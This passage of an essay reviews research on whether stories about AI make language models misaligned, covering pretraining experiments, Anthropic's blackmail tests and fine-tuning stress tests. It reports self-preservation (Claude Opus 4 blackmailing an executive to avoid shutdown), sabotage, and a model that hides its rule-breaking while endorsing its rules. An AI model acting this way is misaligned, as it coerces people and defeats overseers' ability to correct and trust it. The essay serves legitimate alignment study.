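Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the stories matter by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained four main versions:

1. The unfiltered model learned from 550 billion word-pieces, mostly ordinary web text.
2. The filtered model learned from the same amount of text, but with most discussion of AI removed.
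3. The third model learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents in which AIs misbehave.
4. The fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents in which AIs face similar temptations and behave well.

Other language models wrote the extra documents, which imitated research papers, news articles, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

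The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action was always tempting, because it would help an AI pursue many different goals. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503 to check whether the models had learned anything beyond those situations.

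They also tried adding the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining. These are the percentages of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after further training, when the prompt told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless:

| Text used in pretraining | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after further training |
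|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents added in the last 9 per cent | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents added in the last 1 per cent | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but adding misaligned documents throughout did surprisingly little. The unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and the extra documents removed that small advantage. They made no difference on the held-out questions. After further training, the model that had learned from them scored better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily when a model has seen plenty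 of examples of it, but they don't claim to have shown this.

The same kind of document did much more harm when it came late in training. In the last version, the misaligned documents made up less than a thousandth of the text, yet the model chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time. The effect carried over to the held-out questions and partly survived further training. Bad examples can therefore make a model worse, but their timing seems to matter more than their number.

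The effect of fiction is harder to determine because the filter also removed non-fiction. It removed any page that named HAL 9000, Skynet or OpenAI, used the term "large language models", or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most common triggers. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent could have come from losing the novels, the news, the research papers or all of them.

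Tice and colleagues did test fiction alone for the opposite effect, by adding stories about good AIs to the training data. One collection rewrote out-of-copyright books, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories were far less effective than the documents about specific temptations. Much of each story is about scenery and other characters, and a model this small may not connect an AI's kindness to Huck with honesty about its own successor.

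The models were also too small to carry out a plan, so the test measures which of two sentences a model picks. Each version cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each. The fall to 9 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 45 to 51 per cent might not appear in a second run.

### The blackmail tests

Larger models can act out a whole scene. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, had tried to blackmail a company executive to avoid being shut down. Later tests found similar behaviour in models from other companies. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests and learns from emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to elicit blackmail.

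A year later Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Anthropic's explanation. They had considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour.
2. The behaviour had carried over from other training, such as training in practical skills.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

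The researchers now think the third hypothesis largely explains the blackmail. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail test has the model work alone and use tools such as email. Misaligned behaviour also fell as they trained experimental models further, which fits badly with the first two hypotheses.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as pretraining had taught it to expect. They support this with another test, in which the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved often under its own name, and the experiment can't show where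 it learned to play the other characters.

The researchers then had a model write plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. When the researchers trained an experimental model on a large collection of these stories and of documents about the constitution, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Because the model was trained on both, the fall can't be attributed to the stories alone. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

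Many of those 12,000 stories narrate an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this display of good mental health matters, but they admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well. This result conflicts with the failure of the *Huckleberry Finn* approach. Claude is a much more capable model, and its stories focus on the AI's reasons for acting. Either difference could explain why fiction helped in only one case.

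### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. This comes close to saying that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people, but they never tested a model that had learned from everything except science fiction. They added good stories to the training, a remedy that could work whatever caused the blackmail.

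Another of their experiments trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. None of the conversations showed an AI under threat, yet 3 million word-pieces of them reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as 85 million word-pieces of examples that closely resembled the tests. The success of training on good stories therefore doesn't prove that bad stories caused the behaviour, since the same reasoning would also blame bad advice.

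Some direct evidence suggests that fiction influences models. Turner cited research that traced a model's output to the training passages that had influenced it most, one of which featured HAL. A reader, Bronson Schoen, replied that Turner had left out the next passage on the list, which suggested to Schoen that the model understood self-preservation even without fictional AIs. People were writing about wanting to stay alive long before they wrote about computers.

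A fair test would train two capable models on the same text, except that fiction about AI would be removed for one of them, while the news and research papers stayed in. Researchers would then run the blackmail test on both models. Neither study did this, and training a model of Claude's size twice for the purpose would be extremely expensive. It is plausible that science fiction contributed to the blackmail, but nobody has measured how much.

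Even if fiction played a large part, the headline leaves out half of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic says the behaviour came from fiction and gaps in its safety training allowed it. The company can't do much about sixty years of films, but it could extend its safety training, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests after it did so.

### Pressure without a plot

The model's situation may be enough to explain the blackmail, without any influence from fiction. The model has a goal, somebody is about to make that goal impossible, and the emails offer one effective way to prevent it. Kutasov and colleagues quote a transcript in which the model reasons that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve American interests. Omohundro made the same argument about the chess robot, whose goal was to win games.

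On this view, the way to prevent blackmail is to change the situation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that when a 2025 study by Gomez gave ten models an outside channel for raising their concerns, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. That is a larger fall than the good stories produced, and it required no retraining. A believer in the role-playing theory could answer that the channel made the scenario less like a thriller, which would mean that Gomez had lowered t in the earlier formula.

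Hryszko offers a different explanation, which takes its name from Arthur C. Clarke. In Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), we learn that HAL had been given contradictory orders to report information truthfully and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. If the crew were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. Hryszko argues that developers create a similar contradiction in language models by rewarding them both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. In this account, the model normally copes by being agreeable, and turns to threats when being agreeable can't save it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything from Clarke's novel.

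To test this, Hryszko changed how the prompt described the relationship between the model and the people around it, but kept the model's goals and instructions the same. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, threats and other coercive responses fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent. The other three models in the experiment produced too few such responses for a clear comparison. The result shows that the description of the relationship matters, but not why. A friendlier description could reduce the effects of contradictory training, or it could equally make the scene read less like the opening of a thriller.

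Tice and colleagues retrained their four main models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, and all four became misaligned well beyond those subjects. One recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The four included a model whose pretraining text had been filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which is stronger evidence that misalignment doesn't depend on stories about AI. But that model could still have learned from human villains, since the filter left most of them in. This suggests a broader version of the role-playing theory, in which a model can pick up a bad character from almost any writing, including AI fiction.

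The two explanations may be impossible to separate completely, because Omohundro's paper is the kind of text that developers collect from the web to train models. A model that concludes it must stay switched on to reach its goal may have worked this out, or it may be repeating an argument that many people have made.

### How firmly the lessons hold

Independent researchers have tested the remedy more than the suspected cause, with mixed results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about clerks who always maximise profit. They then trained both models to do the job, using 8,192 examples in which the two policies led to the same choice.

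When the policies later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Both models had learned from the same examples, so the examples could not have caused this difference. The result supports the idea behind self-fulfilling misalignment, that descriptions of how AIs behave can determine what a model does when its later training doesn't settle how it should act.

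The effect was also easy to destroy. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation as readily as before, so someone who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change. Training on documents also had less effect on rules that never came up in the examples. It raised the largest model's obedience to these rules from 19 to 53 per cent, even though the documents described them.

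These experiments used an artificial task and mostly a single run of each version. Baines and colleagues also say that the public methods they copied may be worse than the ones companies have. But they also summarise work by two other groups, whose results were mixed too. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the benefits of such documents tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model had to resist pressure.

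If a few later examples can outweigh a large collection of documents about good AIs, they can presumably outweigh novels about bad ones. Fiction would then matter most in situations that later training didn't cover, which is where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from. Developers can't find all of these situations in advance. By 2026 Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for new situations and found models from several companies overriding the people they worked for.

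### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried that readers of Turner's essay would conclude that writers have a duty to stop telling stories that could make models worse. He replied that people need to discuss openly how AIs could go wrong, and that any intervention should be in the AIs. Turner added a note agreeing that pessimists should not keep quiet. He also doubted that their silence would make much difference, given the trillions of other word-pieces in the training text.

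The results from Tice and colleagues support him. Adding aligned documents to unfiltered text reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, far more than filtering did. Doing both reduced them to 4 per cent, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after further training. A developer can therefore leave *Neuromancer* in the collection and add aligned documents, although this lowers scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the documents that worked best even start from the premise of an AI thriller, in which an AI notices that it could deceive its developers or take more power. The AI considers doing so and decides against it.
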